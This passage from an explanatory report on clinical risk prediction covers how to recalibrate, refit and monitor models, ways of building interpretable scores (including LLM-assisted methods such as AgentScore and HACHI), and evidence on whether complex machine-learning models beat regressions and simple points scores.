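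Recalibration can't correct how a model ranks patients, so if a predictor's relationship to the outcome has changed, the hospital has to refit the model by re-estimating its coefficients or rebuilding its trees from local data. But even after Gulati and colleagues re-estimated every coefficient, more than 20% of the pairings remained harmful at thresholds of half or twice the average risk.

| Type of model | To recalibrate | To refit |
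|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Print a new table of risks, or move the thresholds | Work out new points and retrain staff |
| Short regression | Change the constant and rescale the coefficients | Estimate a few coefficients with standard software |
| Boosted model or neural network | Pass the output through a small formula | Retrain on a large local dataset |
| Proprietary model | Do the same outside the model, or move the alert threshold | Use the owner's tools, if there are any |

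Recalibration is almost as easy for a complex model as for a simple one, because the small formula doesn't depend on how the risk was calculated. Recalibrating a simple score such as NEWS2 can even be awkward, because a hospital that changes the thresholds gives up a national standard that visiting nurses and doctors already know.

The advantage of a simple model is that refitting it takes fewer patients. Venema and colleagues treated 25 patients with the outcome per candidate predictor as enough to make overfitting negligible. By that standard, a regression with seven predictors would need 175 and one with 66 would need 1,650. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, they could together refit the short regression after about nine months and the long one after more than seven years, by which time the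 early cases would be out of date. A boosted model would probably need more cases. The Boston system trained its copy of Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters, after its staff had mapped every predictor to the local records. A small hospital can pool data with its neighbours, but this brings back differences between hospitals. It can also use a model that someone else has trained, but this leaves those differences uncorrected.

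A hospital has to monitor a model to know when it needs correcting. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee of clinicians and technical staff, a way for nurses and doctors to report odd results, and a rule that the IT department announces any change to the data the model uses. Changes in the inputs or the number of alerts give the quickest warning, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for patient outcomes. In 2020, the share of patients with a sepsis alert had more than doubled three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases.

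Checks on accuracy are slower and can mislead. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC every week and found no decline, but it would also have looked steady in the hypothetical second hospital, where the predicted risks were nearly twice as high as they should have been. A hospital therefore has to track calibration as well. In the two smallest Boston-system hospitals, with about four sepsis cases a week, either measure would take months to show a problem. Few hospitals seem to act on such checks, since only seven of the 56 models in the review of implemented models had ever been updated.

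For monitoring, the number of predictors again matters more than the form of the calculation. When the laboratory changes its troponin test, a doctor can see at once whether a seven-item score uses troponin and, from the points assigned to it, how much a patient's total could change. With 66 predictors, someone has to check every laboratory, pharmacy and record software change against the list, then run the model on old and new data to measure how much its predicted risks have shifted.

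## How are interpretable risk models built?

A seven-item score is easy to monitor, but someone first has to choose the items, set the cut-offs for abnormal values and assign the points. For most scores in wide use, experts agreed on these choices or researchers derived them by hand from a regression. Newer methods leave some of the choices to an optimisation program or a language model. Depending on the method, the finished model may be a table, a decision tree, a set of graphs or a checklist.

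### Rounding a regression into points

Suppose a logistic regression has four yes-or-no predictors, an intercept of −4 and coefficients of 0.7, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.5. To turn it into a points score, its developers choose a unit, here the smallest coefficient, 0.4. They divide each coefficient by 0.4 to get 1.75, 2.75, 1 and 3.75, then round these to 2, 3, 1 and 4 points. To convert a patient's total points into a risk, they multiply the total by 0.4, add the intercept to get s, and calculate 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

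For a patient with the second and fourth factors, the equation gives s = −4 + 1.1 + 1.5 = −1.4, a risk of 19.8%. The score gives 7 points, so s = −4 + 0.4 × 7 = −1.2, a risk of 23.1%. Rounding raised every coefficient except the third, which stayed the same, so the score overstates the risk for anyone with at least one of the other three factors. For a patient with all four, the equation gives a risk of 43% and the score gives 50%.

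The developers can remove most of this error by re-estimating the conversion. At 0.37 per point instead of 0.4, the patient with 7 points has a risk of 19.6%. But no conversion can separate patients who have the same score because of rounding. The first two factors add up to 5 points, as do the last two, although the equation gives risks of 10.0% and 10.9%. That difference is harmless, but with a coarser unit of 1.5, the points would be 0, 1, 0 and 1, and two of the four predictors would drop out of the score.

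Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, warn that rounding and scaling can harm calibration in ways that are difficult to fix. They also point out that when a rounded score performs poorly, its developers can't tell whether rounding caused the problem or whether no score that short could do better.

Ustun and Rudin give CHADS₂ as an example of a finished score. It estimates the yearly risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose the predictors and points. The doctor adds up the points and reads the risk from a table.

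| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

The score records only whether a patient is 75 or older, which discards information. A 74-year-old whose only risk factor is high blood pressure has an estimated risk of 2.8%. It rises to 4.0% on her 75th birthday and stays there even if she lives to 95. NEWS2 divides its measurements into several bands, but it still ignores changes within a band and jumps at each edge. If the woman with pneumonia went from 22 breaths a minute to 24, her total would stay at 6. At 25 it would rise to 7, and the critical care team would be called. Narrower bands lose less information but make the table longer.

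### Searching for the best whole-number score

Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, avoids rounding by considering only whole-number points from the start. It looks for the score that minimises

average of ln(1 + e^(−ys)) + C × (number of predictors used),

where s is a patient's total, including a constant, and y is +1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The logarithm, called the logistic loss, penalises the model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. A patient who deteriorates after a predicted risk of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum, and one who deteriorates after a predicted risk of 20% adds 1.61. C is the price of a predictor. An extra one earns its place only if it lowers the average loss by more than C.

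With 50 candidate predictors and points from −5 to 5, there are 11⁵⁰ possible scores, far too many to try. RiskSLIM replaces the loss with a simpler approximation made of flat surfaces, which never exceeds the true loss and is quick to calculate. It improves the approximation wherever it finds a promising score, and discards groups of scores once it can show that none of them beats the best one found so far. If the search finishes, it yields a proof, or certificate, that no other score within the same limits has a lower value of the formula. If a certified score is poor, developers know that the limits are too tight and that they should allow more predictors or more points.

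Researchers can also build clinical requirements into the search, such as a rule that risk must never fall as a measurement gets worse. They have used RiskSLIM to build a short screening questionnaire for adult ADHD and, with Massachusetts General Hospital, a seizure score for intensive care.

Allowing only whole-number points also makes RiskSLIM's weights coarse. RiskSLIM puts the total score, s, directly into the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so each point multiplies the odds of the outcome by e, or about 2.7. In CHADS₂ a point multiplies them by only about 1.5. RiskSLIM would have to give a factor that weak either no points or one point, which is nearly two and a half times its proper weight.

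FasterRisk, a later method, uses an approximate search that handles larger problems but does not prove that its score is the best. AutoScore is closer to the traditional approach. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) ran it as a pipeline in which a random forest ranks the predictors, a program cuts each continuous one into four bands with equal numbers of patients, and the bands receive points adding up to at most 100. This produces a table much like the NEWS2 chart, but with larger numbers to add. Its cut-offs may also look odd to a doctor, since one might fall at a pulse of 87 only because a quarter of the patients had a faster one.

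All these methods select among predictors that carry overlapping information. Urea and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail, so fitting the model to a slightly different sample of patients may replace one with the other and hardly change the accuracy. A certificate does not prevent this, because it proves only that a score is best for the patients in the dataset. A predictor that a score leaves out may therefore still be important.

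### Trees that find the sickest patients first

Older programs grow a decision tree greedily. They pick the question that best separates the patients, then the best next question for each answer, and never go back to see whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Newer programs search for the best whole tree. Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, give the usual objective for these optimal sparse trees:

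share of patients misclassified + λ × (number of leaves).

If λ is 0.005, an extra leaf has to correct at least five errors per 1,000 patients.

This objective suits yes-or-no decisions better than risk estimates. If 10% of ward patients deteriorate, one leaf may have a risk of 30% and another 2%, but the tree predicts that patients in both will stay well. Merging the two leaves adds no errors and lowers the objective by λ, so the search would merge them, even though a nurse would want to know which patients are at higher risk.

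Babbar and colleagues' falling trees deal with part of this problem by controlling the order of the risks. Wherever one answer gives a final risk and the other leads to more questions, that risk must be at least as high as any risk further along, so high-risk patients tend to need fewer questions. For example, a nurse using such a tree on a ward might first check whether the patient is breathing more than 30 times a minute. If so, her risk is 40% and the nurse can stop. If not, the nurse checks whether her systolic blood pressure is below 90, and if it is, her risk is 25%.

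A falling rule list, an older kind of model, allows only one such path. A falling tree can also contain questions where both answers lead to more questions, so that patients on oxygen, for example, get different questions from everyone else. The program minimises the share of misclassified patients plus a fixed penalty for each of these questions. The developers also set a maximum depth and a minimum number of patients per leaf.

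Babbar and colleagues tested falling trees on 21 public datasets, most of them not medical. On a heart disease dataset, falling trees misclassified 22.3% of new patients, while ordinary optimal trees misclassified 20.3%. But falling trees missed fewer of the patients with the disease (19.8% vs. 23.7%) and needed fewer questions on average to classify those patients (2.7 vs. 3.3). Branching can make a large difference, as on a breast cancer dataset where falling rule lists missed 22% of positive cases and falling trees missed 7.5%.

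The program finds every falling tree whose performance is close to the best, so clinicians can choose one that makes medical sense. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, it found an average of 1,248 such trees, but on the heart disease data it found only one for each random split of the patients. When hundreds of trees are almost equally good, a small change in the data can easily make a different tree the best, with different questions. If a hospital refits its tree every year, staff may have to learn a new one each time, even though the patients have hardly changed.

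A tree may also need data that aren't available when a patient is admitted. Babbar and colleagues' example tree for intensive care predicts death from the worst value of each measurement in the first 24 hours. A doctor can read it in seconds but has to wait a day after admitting a patient to use it.

### One curve per predictor

An additive model keeps continuous measurements continuous. It calculates

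s = constant + f₁(breathing rate) + f₂(pulse) + …

and converts s into a risk with the same formula as logistic regression. In a regression each f is a straight line. In an additive model it can be a curve, so risk can be high for both very slow and very fast breathing without anyone choosing bands.

The explainable boosting machine is an additive model fitted by gradient boosting. Each small tree uses only one predictor, and the program cycles through the predictors many times, making a small correction at each step. It then adds up the trees for each predictor to form a single curve, such as one for breathing rate and another for pulse. Some versions also include a few pairs of predictors, which are shown as coloured grids instead of curves.

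The doctor gets a set of graphs. For the woman with pneumonia, the doctor would find 22 on the breathing-rate graph, read off the height of the curve, do the same on every other graph and add up the heights. In practice software would do this, but the doctor can still check the graphs for implausible patterns, such as asthma lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The curves in an explainable boosting machine can make it more accurate than simpler readable models. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of model for detecting depression from blood chemistry in UK Biobank, a large British health study. After training on 3,000 people, the explainable boosting machine classified 65.2% of new people correctly, logistic regression 63.3% and a decision tree 59.1%. Half of the people tested had depression, so guessing would be correct about 50% of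 the time.

However, an additive model gets harder to read as predictors are added. One with the 97 predictors of eCARTv5 would give a doctor 97 graphs to check, and there would be 4,656 possible pairs to consider for grids. Nobody is likely to check them all, just as nobody checks a 500-term regression. Overlapping predictors also make the graphs harder to interpret. The fit can divide the shared effect of urea and creatinine between their two curves in many ways, so neither curve alone shows how dangerous kidney failure is.

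### Checklists of equal points

The simplest scores give every item 1 point. A checklist of this kind has M yes-or-no items, and the patient counts as high risk if at least N of them are true. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite a 1979 result that equal weights often predict about as well as fitted ones. An earlier method, Optimal Checklists, chooses the items and the threshold N by an exact search similar to RiskSLIM's.

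That search can choose only from columns someone has already prepared. If the dataset contains heart rate and blood pressure but not the ratio between them, the ratio can't appear on the checklist. There are too many possibilities to prepare them all in advance. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues estimate that 50 variables yield about 7.6 trillion possible rules, including ratios, changes over time and pairs of conditions. Testing them all at a tenth of a second each would take 24,000 years.

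AgentScore uses a language model to propose rules that are likely to be worth testing. The model receives a description of the dataset and summary statistics, but no individual patient records. It writes rules in a fixed format, such as "urea at least 30" or "heart rate divided by mean blood pressure at least 1.5". An ordinary program then tests each rule on patient data. It rejects any rule with an AUROC below 0.60 on its own, and most rules that flag nearly the same patients as one it has already kept. The language model reviews the remaining rules and can reject those that make no clinical sense. It then proposes checklists of up to six rules, which can be used without a language model once finished. The program measures how well each checklist ranks patients and sets its threshold.

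One of AgentScore's checklists estimates which people with cystic fibrosis will die within three years. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for someone healthy. A patient gets 1 point for each of these:

- FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years.
- FEV₁ is 50% or less.
- FEV₁ is 30% or less.
- The patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home.

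Two points mean high risk. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less gets 2 points from FEV₁ alone, because they also meet the 50% rule. The overlapping rules therefore reintroduce unequal weights into the checklist.

### AgentScore's results

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight prediction tasks, using records from a Boston hospital and from 208 hospitals across the United States. Two tasks were to predict death in hospital among patients with atrial fibrillation or heart failure. Four were to predict a long stay, one kidney injury, and one the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. The table gives each method's average AUROC on patients held back from training.

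| Method | Mean AUROC | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 | Up to four questions per patient |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | Equation with decimal coefficients |
| AutoScore | 0.72 | Table with up to 100 points |
| AgentScore | 0.71 | Up to six items, 1 point each |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 | Up to six items, +1 or −1 each |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 | Up to six items, +1 or −1 each |
| Rounded regressions | 0.60 to 0.65 | Items worth +1 or −1 |
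| Optimal Checklists | 0.62 | Up to six items, 1 point each |

Six tick boxes came impressively close to a regression that could draw on 60 to 75 predictors. Their lead over RiskSLIM and FasterRisk is less convincing, because Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues limited both methods to points of −1, 0 and +1 to make the comparison even. Both methods' main strength is that they can choose larger whole numbers, and the limit removed it. Under the same limit, some of the rounded regressions lost every predictor and did no better than chance, as one would expect from the earlier example with the coarse unit.

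AutoScore's results show that using bands can improve or worsen predictions. It beat logistic regression on both tasks predicting death (0.82 against 0.77, and 0.81 against 0.76) and on kidney injury (0.84 against 0.78), perhaps because risk in those tasks does not follow a straight line. It did worse at predicting long stays in intensive care (0.63 against 0.69).

The kidney result also needs caution because AgentScore's checklist may partly recognise acute kidney injury instead of predicting it. Doctors diagnose the injury from a rise in creatinine, and one of the checklist's four rules is that the patient's creatinine is in the top quarter. The paper's measurement window for this task runs up to 245 hours after admission, so some of the creatinine results may come from patients whose kidneys had already failed.

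AgentScore's mean AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59 when a language model wrote the checklists without any check against data. FasterRisk reached 0.69 when it chose from AgentScore's rules, so good rules helped other methods only a little. Cheaper language models did nearly as well as GPT-5, which the main tests used.

AgentScore was also externally validated on two tasks. For deaths in intensive care, it was trained on one hospital's patients and had an AUROC of 0.74 at another. It beat two established scores, SOFA and SAPS-I, but Optimal Checklists reached 0.76. For cystic fibrosis, it was trained on British patients and had an AUROC of 0.60 in Canadian ones. This was better than the existing guideline rules for lung transplant referral and far better than Optimal Checklists, which did worse than chance at 0.45, but it is still weak for such a serious decision. When a random 25% of the measurements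 were missing, AgentScore's AUROC fell to 0.69 for intensive care deaths and 0.58 for cystic fibrosis.

### Readable but hard to use

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues built AgentScore on the idea that a readable model can still be undeployable. They call a model deployable if staff can carry it out reliably where they work. A regression that includes 0.41 × age is clear, but a nurse can't multiply by 0.41 while a patient is deteriorating. With a decision tree, she may have to keep track of several branches, and with an additive model, she has to read a set of graphs. Any of these models may also need a blood test that the ward doesn't routinely do.

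In a survey, 18 clinicians from six countries compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk, assuming that both were equally accurate. They preferred the AgentScore checklist in 81% of the comparisons and thought it easier to apply at the bedside in 71%. But they were also fairly willing to use scores that need mental arithmetic, rating their willingness 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for checklists in which every item is worth the same number of points.

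The distinction is sound, and it matters most for an ambulance crew or a clinic without a connected record system. The case for equal points is weaker. Nurses add up NEWS2 by hand even though it gives up to 3 points per measurement, and CHADS₂ also has unequal points, with 2 for a stroke. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues accept that unequal points do no harm when software does the adding, as it can in any hospital that displays scores in its EHR.

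Some of their own checklists are hard to use at the bedside because they require calculating ratios. The one for deaths from heart failure asks whether bicarbonate divided by chloride is below 0.2, and the one for kidney injury needs the ratio of urea to creatinine. They suggest that software could calculate these ratios as soon as the results arrive, but that would mean starting to connect the checklist to the hospital's records.

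### Rules written as a program

Xu and colleagues' method, Medical Heuristic Learning, has a language model write the whole risk model as a short computer program. Given only the predictors' names and a description of the task, the language model makes a table suggesting how each predictor should affect risk and at what value it becomes dangerous. It then uses this table and a statistical summary of each predictor in the training data to write a first program, either as a series of if-then rules or as weighted points.

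The language model then receives a sample of patients the program got wrong, including some the previous version got right, and makes a small change to the program. This step repeats several times. Each version is kept even if it does worse, and at the end ordinary code selects the one that did best on a separate group of patients. In one example, the first version flagged about 95% of patients with the outcome but cleared only 15% of those without it, and later versions balanced the two rates. Unlike AgentScore, this process sends individual patients' data to the language model, which a hospital's privacy rules may forbid.

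A clinician receives a page of code with a comment explaining each branch. Anyone who can follow if-then statements can check it, and the saved versions show when and why each rule changed. But the program outputs only yes or no, not a probability, so a hospital can't check calibration or choose its own action threshold.

Xu and colleagues compared the method with ten others on the depression data and on a private critical care database. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of true cases that a model flags with the share of flagged patients who are true cases. They conclude that the method performs about as well as the best alternatives and has an advantage when data are scarce.

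F1 makes a model that flags too many people look better than it is. Half of the patients in each test set had the outcome, so flagging everyone would find all the true cases and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.667. On the depression data, Medical Heuristic Learning had an F1 between 0.587 and 0.623, lower than flagging everyone at every training set size. Trained on 3,000 people, it classified 56.1% of new people correctly, compared with 63.3% for logistic regression.

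It did better on the critical care data. With ten patients to learn from, it got 64.1% right, compared with 58.2% for the explainable boosting machine and 57.3% for logistic regression. Medical knowledge from the language model evidently makes up for some missing data, but few hospitals that want a risk model have so few patients to build it from. With 50 patients, the explainable boosting machine led by 70.3% to 68.0%, and with 1,000 it led by 76.5% to 70.8%.

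Xu and colleagues also report an advantage when one outcome is rare in the training data. When the training data had 50 people without depression for every person with it, logistic regression found 0.7% of the cases in a balanced test group, and their method found 37.7%. But they had the regression flag only people with a predicted risk of 50% or more, and a regression trained on data where cases are rare predicts a risk that high for almost nobody. Changing the regression's constant term or lowering the threshold would probably have removed much of the gap.

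In a last experiment, the hospital stops recording one set of sepsis criteria, SIRS, and starts recording another, SOFA. Revising the old program with 40 new patients gave an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.665 for a program written from scratch. The share of patients classified correctly did not improve (58.9% against 59.1%), because the revised program mainly flagged more people. Revising the program makes maintenance easier to follow, since a doctor can see exactly which lines changed.

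### Clinicians who correct the search

*Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method that gives clinicians a larger role and builds models from doctors' and nurses' notes. A language model picks out key phrases from each note, and a regression finds which phrases are associated with the outcome. The language model turns these into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, and answers them for every note. A program then fits a logistic regression to the answers, replacing one question at a time whenever another works better. After each full round, clinicians and data scientists spend an hour or two reviewing the model and rewrite the instructions for the next round.

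One team set out to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, so that fewer would need a CT scan. The data came from two children's emergency departments in California, with 400 cases and 400 controls. The first model had five questions and an AUROC of 0.92, but one question was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually know only after a scan. Some children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis, and some notes mentioned scan results even though the team had filtered notes by time. Another question was only whether the note mentioned a standard coma scale, which depends more on the doctor's writing habits than on the child. The team removed the affected cases, leaving 304, and the same model's AUROC fell to 0.88.

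In the second model, a normal result on the coma scale raised the predicted risk. The team therefore required each effect to run in the direction the language model predicted on medical grounds. The third model looked sensible and had an overall AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC was 0.93 at one hospital and only 0.71 at the other, which had supplied a quarter of the children. Giving both hospitals equal weight in the fourth round raised the lower figure to 0.86 and left the higher one unchanged. Reading the questions had exposed the brain-bleed error, but the team found the gap between hospitals only by testing the model separately at each one.

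The final model uses loss of consciousness (coefficient 1.58), altered mental state (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) and a normal gait (−0.22). A doctor can assess these during the visit without a language model. Dividing the coefficients by 0.25 and rounding to whole numbers would give 6, 3, 1, 0 and −1 points, so head trauma would drop out of the score.

HACHI's model had an overall AUROC of 0.91. PECARN, the rule that emergency departments most often use for this decision, reached 0.75 on the same notes, and a regression on risk factors from a medical literature search tool reached 0.85. With thresholds set to find about 90% of injuries, HACHI's model found 91% and correctly cleared 81% of uninjured children, while PECARN found 94% and cleared 56%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PECARN, whose designers wanted it to miss almost no injuries and did not intend it for use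 on notes. HACHI's model misses 9 of every 100 injured children, so it could not replace PECARN without a lower threshold, at which it would avoid fewer scans.

The other project predicted kidney injury after general surgery from anaesthetists' notes on 1,600 patients, half of whom had developed it. The first ten-question model had an AUROC of only 0.60. The clinicians noticed that none of the questions were about the operation, and adding surgical risks raised the AUROC to 0.70. They then asked for precise definitions, such as "heart rate above 100" instead of "fast heart rate", and suggested including medications. The third model reached 0.73, and 0.76 on patients from a later period. An older published score had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66 in the first period and 0.67 in the later one. At a threshold that identified 92% of the patients who developed kidney injury, the new model correctly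 ruled it out in only 31% of the others.

The brain injury project also shows how unstable the choice of predictors can be. Only one question, loss of consciousness, appeared in all four models, yet the AUROC on the cleaned data stayed between 0.88 and 0.91. Some of the changes in the questions came from new instructions and new weights, but several different sets of five questions evidently predict about equally well.

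Neither model is ready for use yet. Both teams chose samples in which about half of the patients had the outcome, so someone would first have to correct the predicted risks, as the developers of eCARTv5 did. The coefficients also come from doctors' notes. A note may omit a headache because the child had none or because nobody asked, whereas a doctor using the model will ask every time. Feng and colleagues call for prospective tests, which would show whether the model still works when the answers come from the patient instead of the note.

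## How much accuracy does a simple model give up?

HACHI's five-question model for children's head injuries had a much higher AUROC than PECARN, the established rule. Complexity doesn't explain the gain, because the model has only five coefficients, which anyone can read. Much of the gain probably came from fitting the model to these two hospitals' own notes and choosing questions that the notes could answer. Papers that report a gain for machine learning often compare a new model with an old score in the same way, so part of their gain may not come from complexity either.

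### Three comparisons

Suppose a hospital uses a seven-item score that is 15 years old, and researchers build a boosted model with 60 predictors from the hospital's records. They could compare the new model with the score as published, with a refitted score whose points are re-estimated on the boosted model's training patients, or with a logistic regression given the same 60 predictors and training patients. The AUROCs in this table are invented.

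| Model | AUROC | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Old seven-item score | 0.75 | |
| The same seven items, refitted | 0.78 | Newer, local patients |
| Regression with 60 predictors | 0.82 | 53 more predictors and no rounding |
| Boosted model with 60 predictors | 0.83 | A complex calculation |

A paper that gave only the first and last rows would show a gain of 0.08, but the complex calculation contributed only 0.01 of that, the difference between the last two rows. Comparing the second row with the fourth shows that a hospital would lose 0.05 by using a short score, mostly because the score leaves out predictors.

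Even a comparison with regression can be unfair. Researchers may spend far more time tuning their new model than the regression, and may not let the regression fit curved relationships. Some also use different predictors in the two models. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* reviewed 12 studies and rated three at high risk of bias, all because the machine-learning model and the regression used different predictors.

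### The 2019 review

The best-known evidence against complex models is *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019). It covered 71 studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that had tested both logistic regression and machine learning, with 282 comparisons between them. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was zero. In the other 137, which were more likely to be flawed, machine learning was ahead by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81.

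The review is now mainly of historical interest. Its most common machine-learning method was the classification tree, used in 30 studies. Such trees are often readable, so the review did not strictly compare complex models with simple ones. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines came next, ahead of gradient boosting. The median study had 1,250 patients and only eight outcome events per predictor, too few for most complex models to reach their full accuracy. The average result is also consistent with a small difference. If a regression has an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% interval for machine learning runs from about 0.71 to 0.78.

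Hu adds that the review pooled only the AUROC, because 79% of the studies did not address calibration and only one reported clinical utility. The review also did not examine whether sample size, the number of predictors or tuning explained why machine learning did better in some studies than others.

### Newer reviews that favour machine learning

Yu, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores*, reviewed ten studies of heart attack patients whose doctors had reopened a blocked artery, and pooled results from four of them. The average AUROC for predicting death was 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for established scores such as GRACE and TIMI.

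This compares new models with old scores. The new models had between 13 and 136 candidate predictors, and researchers usually tested them on patients from the same source as the training data. Yu and colleagues also counted logistic regression as machine learning if a study's authors did, and in three of the ten studies the best "machine learning" model was a regression.

The gains were also smaller in the more convincing studies. One study of 656 patients at a single hospital reported an AUROC of 0.99 for a boosted model and 0.80 for GRACE. In another, with 25,475 patients and an external validation, a random forest reached 0.91 and GRACE 0.88. Across the pooled results, machine-learning models had lower AUROCs in studies with more patients, as one would expect if overfitting had inflated the results of small studies.

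Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, found a similar gain for detecting obstructive coronary artery disease, a serious narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Across 12 studies with 89,143 patients, machine learning's AUROC was 0.09 higher on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.13). Two of the studies compared machine learning with the Framingham Risk Score, a weak comparison because that score estimates the long-term risk of heart disease, not whether an artery is narrow now. In two of the 12, the machine-learning model was again a logistic regression. When a study had tried several models on one dataset, Guo and colleagues used the best one.

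They also averaged each method's AUROC across all 41 studies in their review and got 0.78 for logistic regression, 0.81 for random forests and 0.82 for XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program. The intervals overlap widely, and the averages come from partly different studies with different patients. If the averages are roughly right, the complex calculation accounts for less than half of the 0.09.

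Other reviews compare the average results of regressions and machine-learning models from different studies, which is even weaker evidence. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors remove the clot. The regressions had a mean AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and the machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98).

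*Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers leaks after stomach cancer surgery and reports averages of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression. The machine-learning average comes from only two studies, and the difference could be due to chance. The timing of the predictors seemed to matter at least as much. Models that used measurements taken after the operation averaged 0.843, compared with 0.748 for those that used only information from before or during it. That comparison also depends on two studies, and models that need postoperative measurements can't help a surgeon plan the operation.

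### The same patients and the same predictors

The accuracy advantage of complex models mostly shrinks when researchers make the comparison more even. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in hospital. In the nine studies that tried several types of model on the same dataset, more complex models had no consistent advantage.

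In one of the nine studies, researchers tested three models on a separate group of 5,366 surgical patients. The AUROC was 0.86 to 0.90 for a boosted model, 0.86 to 0.89 for a penalised regression and 0.84 to 0.88 for an ordinary regression. In another, with 51,457 surgical patients, a random forest and a readable additive model tied for the highest AUROC, at about 0.85. A lead in the original data may not hold for other patients. In a third study, a boosted model had the highest AUROC in the original data, at 0.92, but a random forest did best on patients from elsewhere, at 0.72.

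A comparison in heart surgery included far more patients. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 227,087 operations in a British registry. Boosted trees and random forests used predictors shared with EuroSCORE II, a published regression model for the risk of death. Their AUROC was about 0.83, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II. Even this small gap may overstate the value of complexity, because the researchers fitted the new models to British patients but kept EuroSCORE II's old coefficients. The complex models were no better calibrated than EuroSCORE II, and their gain in net benefit was modest.

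Larger gains from complex models in heart surgery tend to come from smaller studies or from extra information. In a study of 5,443 patients at one centre, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.87, while the established scores and a regression had 0.70 to 0.74. But the researchers included measurements taken during surgery, which nobody has when deciding whether to operate. In a study of 8,493 bypass patients with high blood pressure, logistic regression had a higher AUROC (0.82) than a random forest, a neural network and boosted trees.

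A new model can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak one. For example, the risk score EuroSCORE II greatly underestimates deaths after surgery for a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Magouliotis and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test new models for these patients against GERAADA, a score designed for this condition.

The largest recent test of a neural network against a regression comes from British general practice. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of 570,125 older patients to predict an emergency hospital admission within a year. Their neural network treated each record as a sequence of events and accounted for the time between them. Their regression used LASSO, a penalty that drops weak predictors.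 When they repeatedly held back part of the training data for testing, the network scored 0.712 and the regression 0.705. On a separate test set, the regression scored 0.733, a random forest 0.710 and the network 0.702.

The network was also badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1, and the slope is lower when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Aslam and colleagues report slopes of 0.82 for the regression, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.39 for the network, even after a recalibration step that should have brought each close to 1. Something may have gone wrong in fitting the network, so a better-fitted one might have performed best. The result is also weak evidence about short scores, because the regression could choose from records of 260 conditions and may use too many of them to be readable.

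| Evidence | Rival of the new model | Result for complex or machine-learning models | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after reopening an artery (Yu and colleagues) | Old scores | AUROC 0.09 higher | Low in most studies, but only two of ten had external validation |
| Narrowed coronary arteries (Guo and colleagues) | Mostly old scores | AUROC 0.09 higher | High for 33 of 86 models |
| Leak after stomach surgery (Sun and colleagues) | Regressions in other studies | AUROC 0.07 higher, possibly by chance | High in 17 of 18 studies |
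| Delirium (Huang and colleagues) | Other models on the same data, in nine studies | No consistent gain | High in 11 of 29 studies, unclear in 10 |
| Death after heart surgery (Magouliotis and colleagues) | Old regression with shared predictors, in the largest study | AUROC about 0.01 higher | No formal rating |
| Emergency admission (Aslam and colleagues) | Regression on the same records | AUROC 0.02 to 0.03 lower | No formal rating |

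A complex model's advantage over a simple one shrinks as researchers match the predictors and patients used for each more closely. For a table of ordinary clinical measurements, a carefully built regression probably gives up between 0 and about 0.02 of AUROC. A short points score can lose much more because it leaves out most of the measurements.

### Six early warning scores at Yale New Haven

The ward task from the first section shows how large that loss can be. Edelson and colleagues compared six early warning scores at seven Yale New Haven Health System hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, using 362,926 general-ward stays between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 of these stays (4.6%), the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care.

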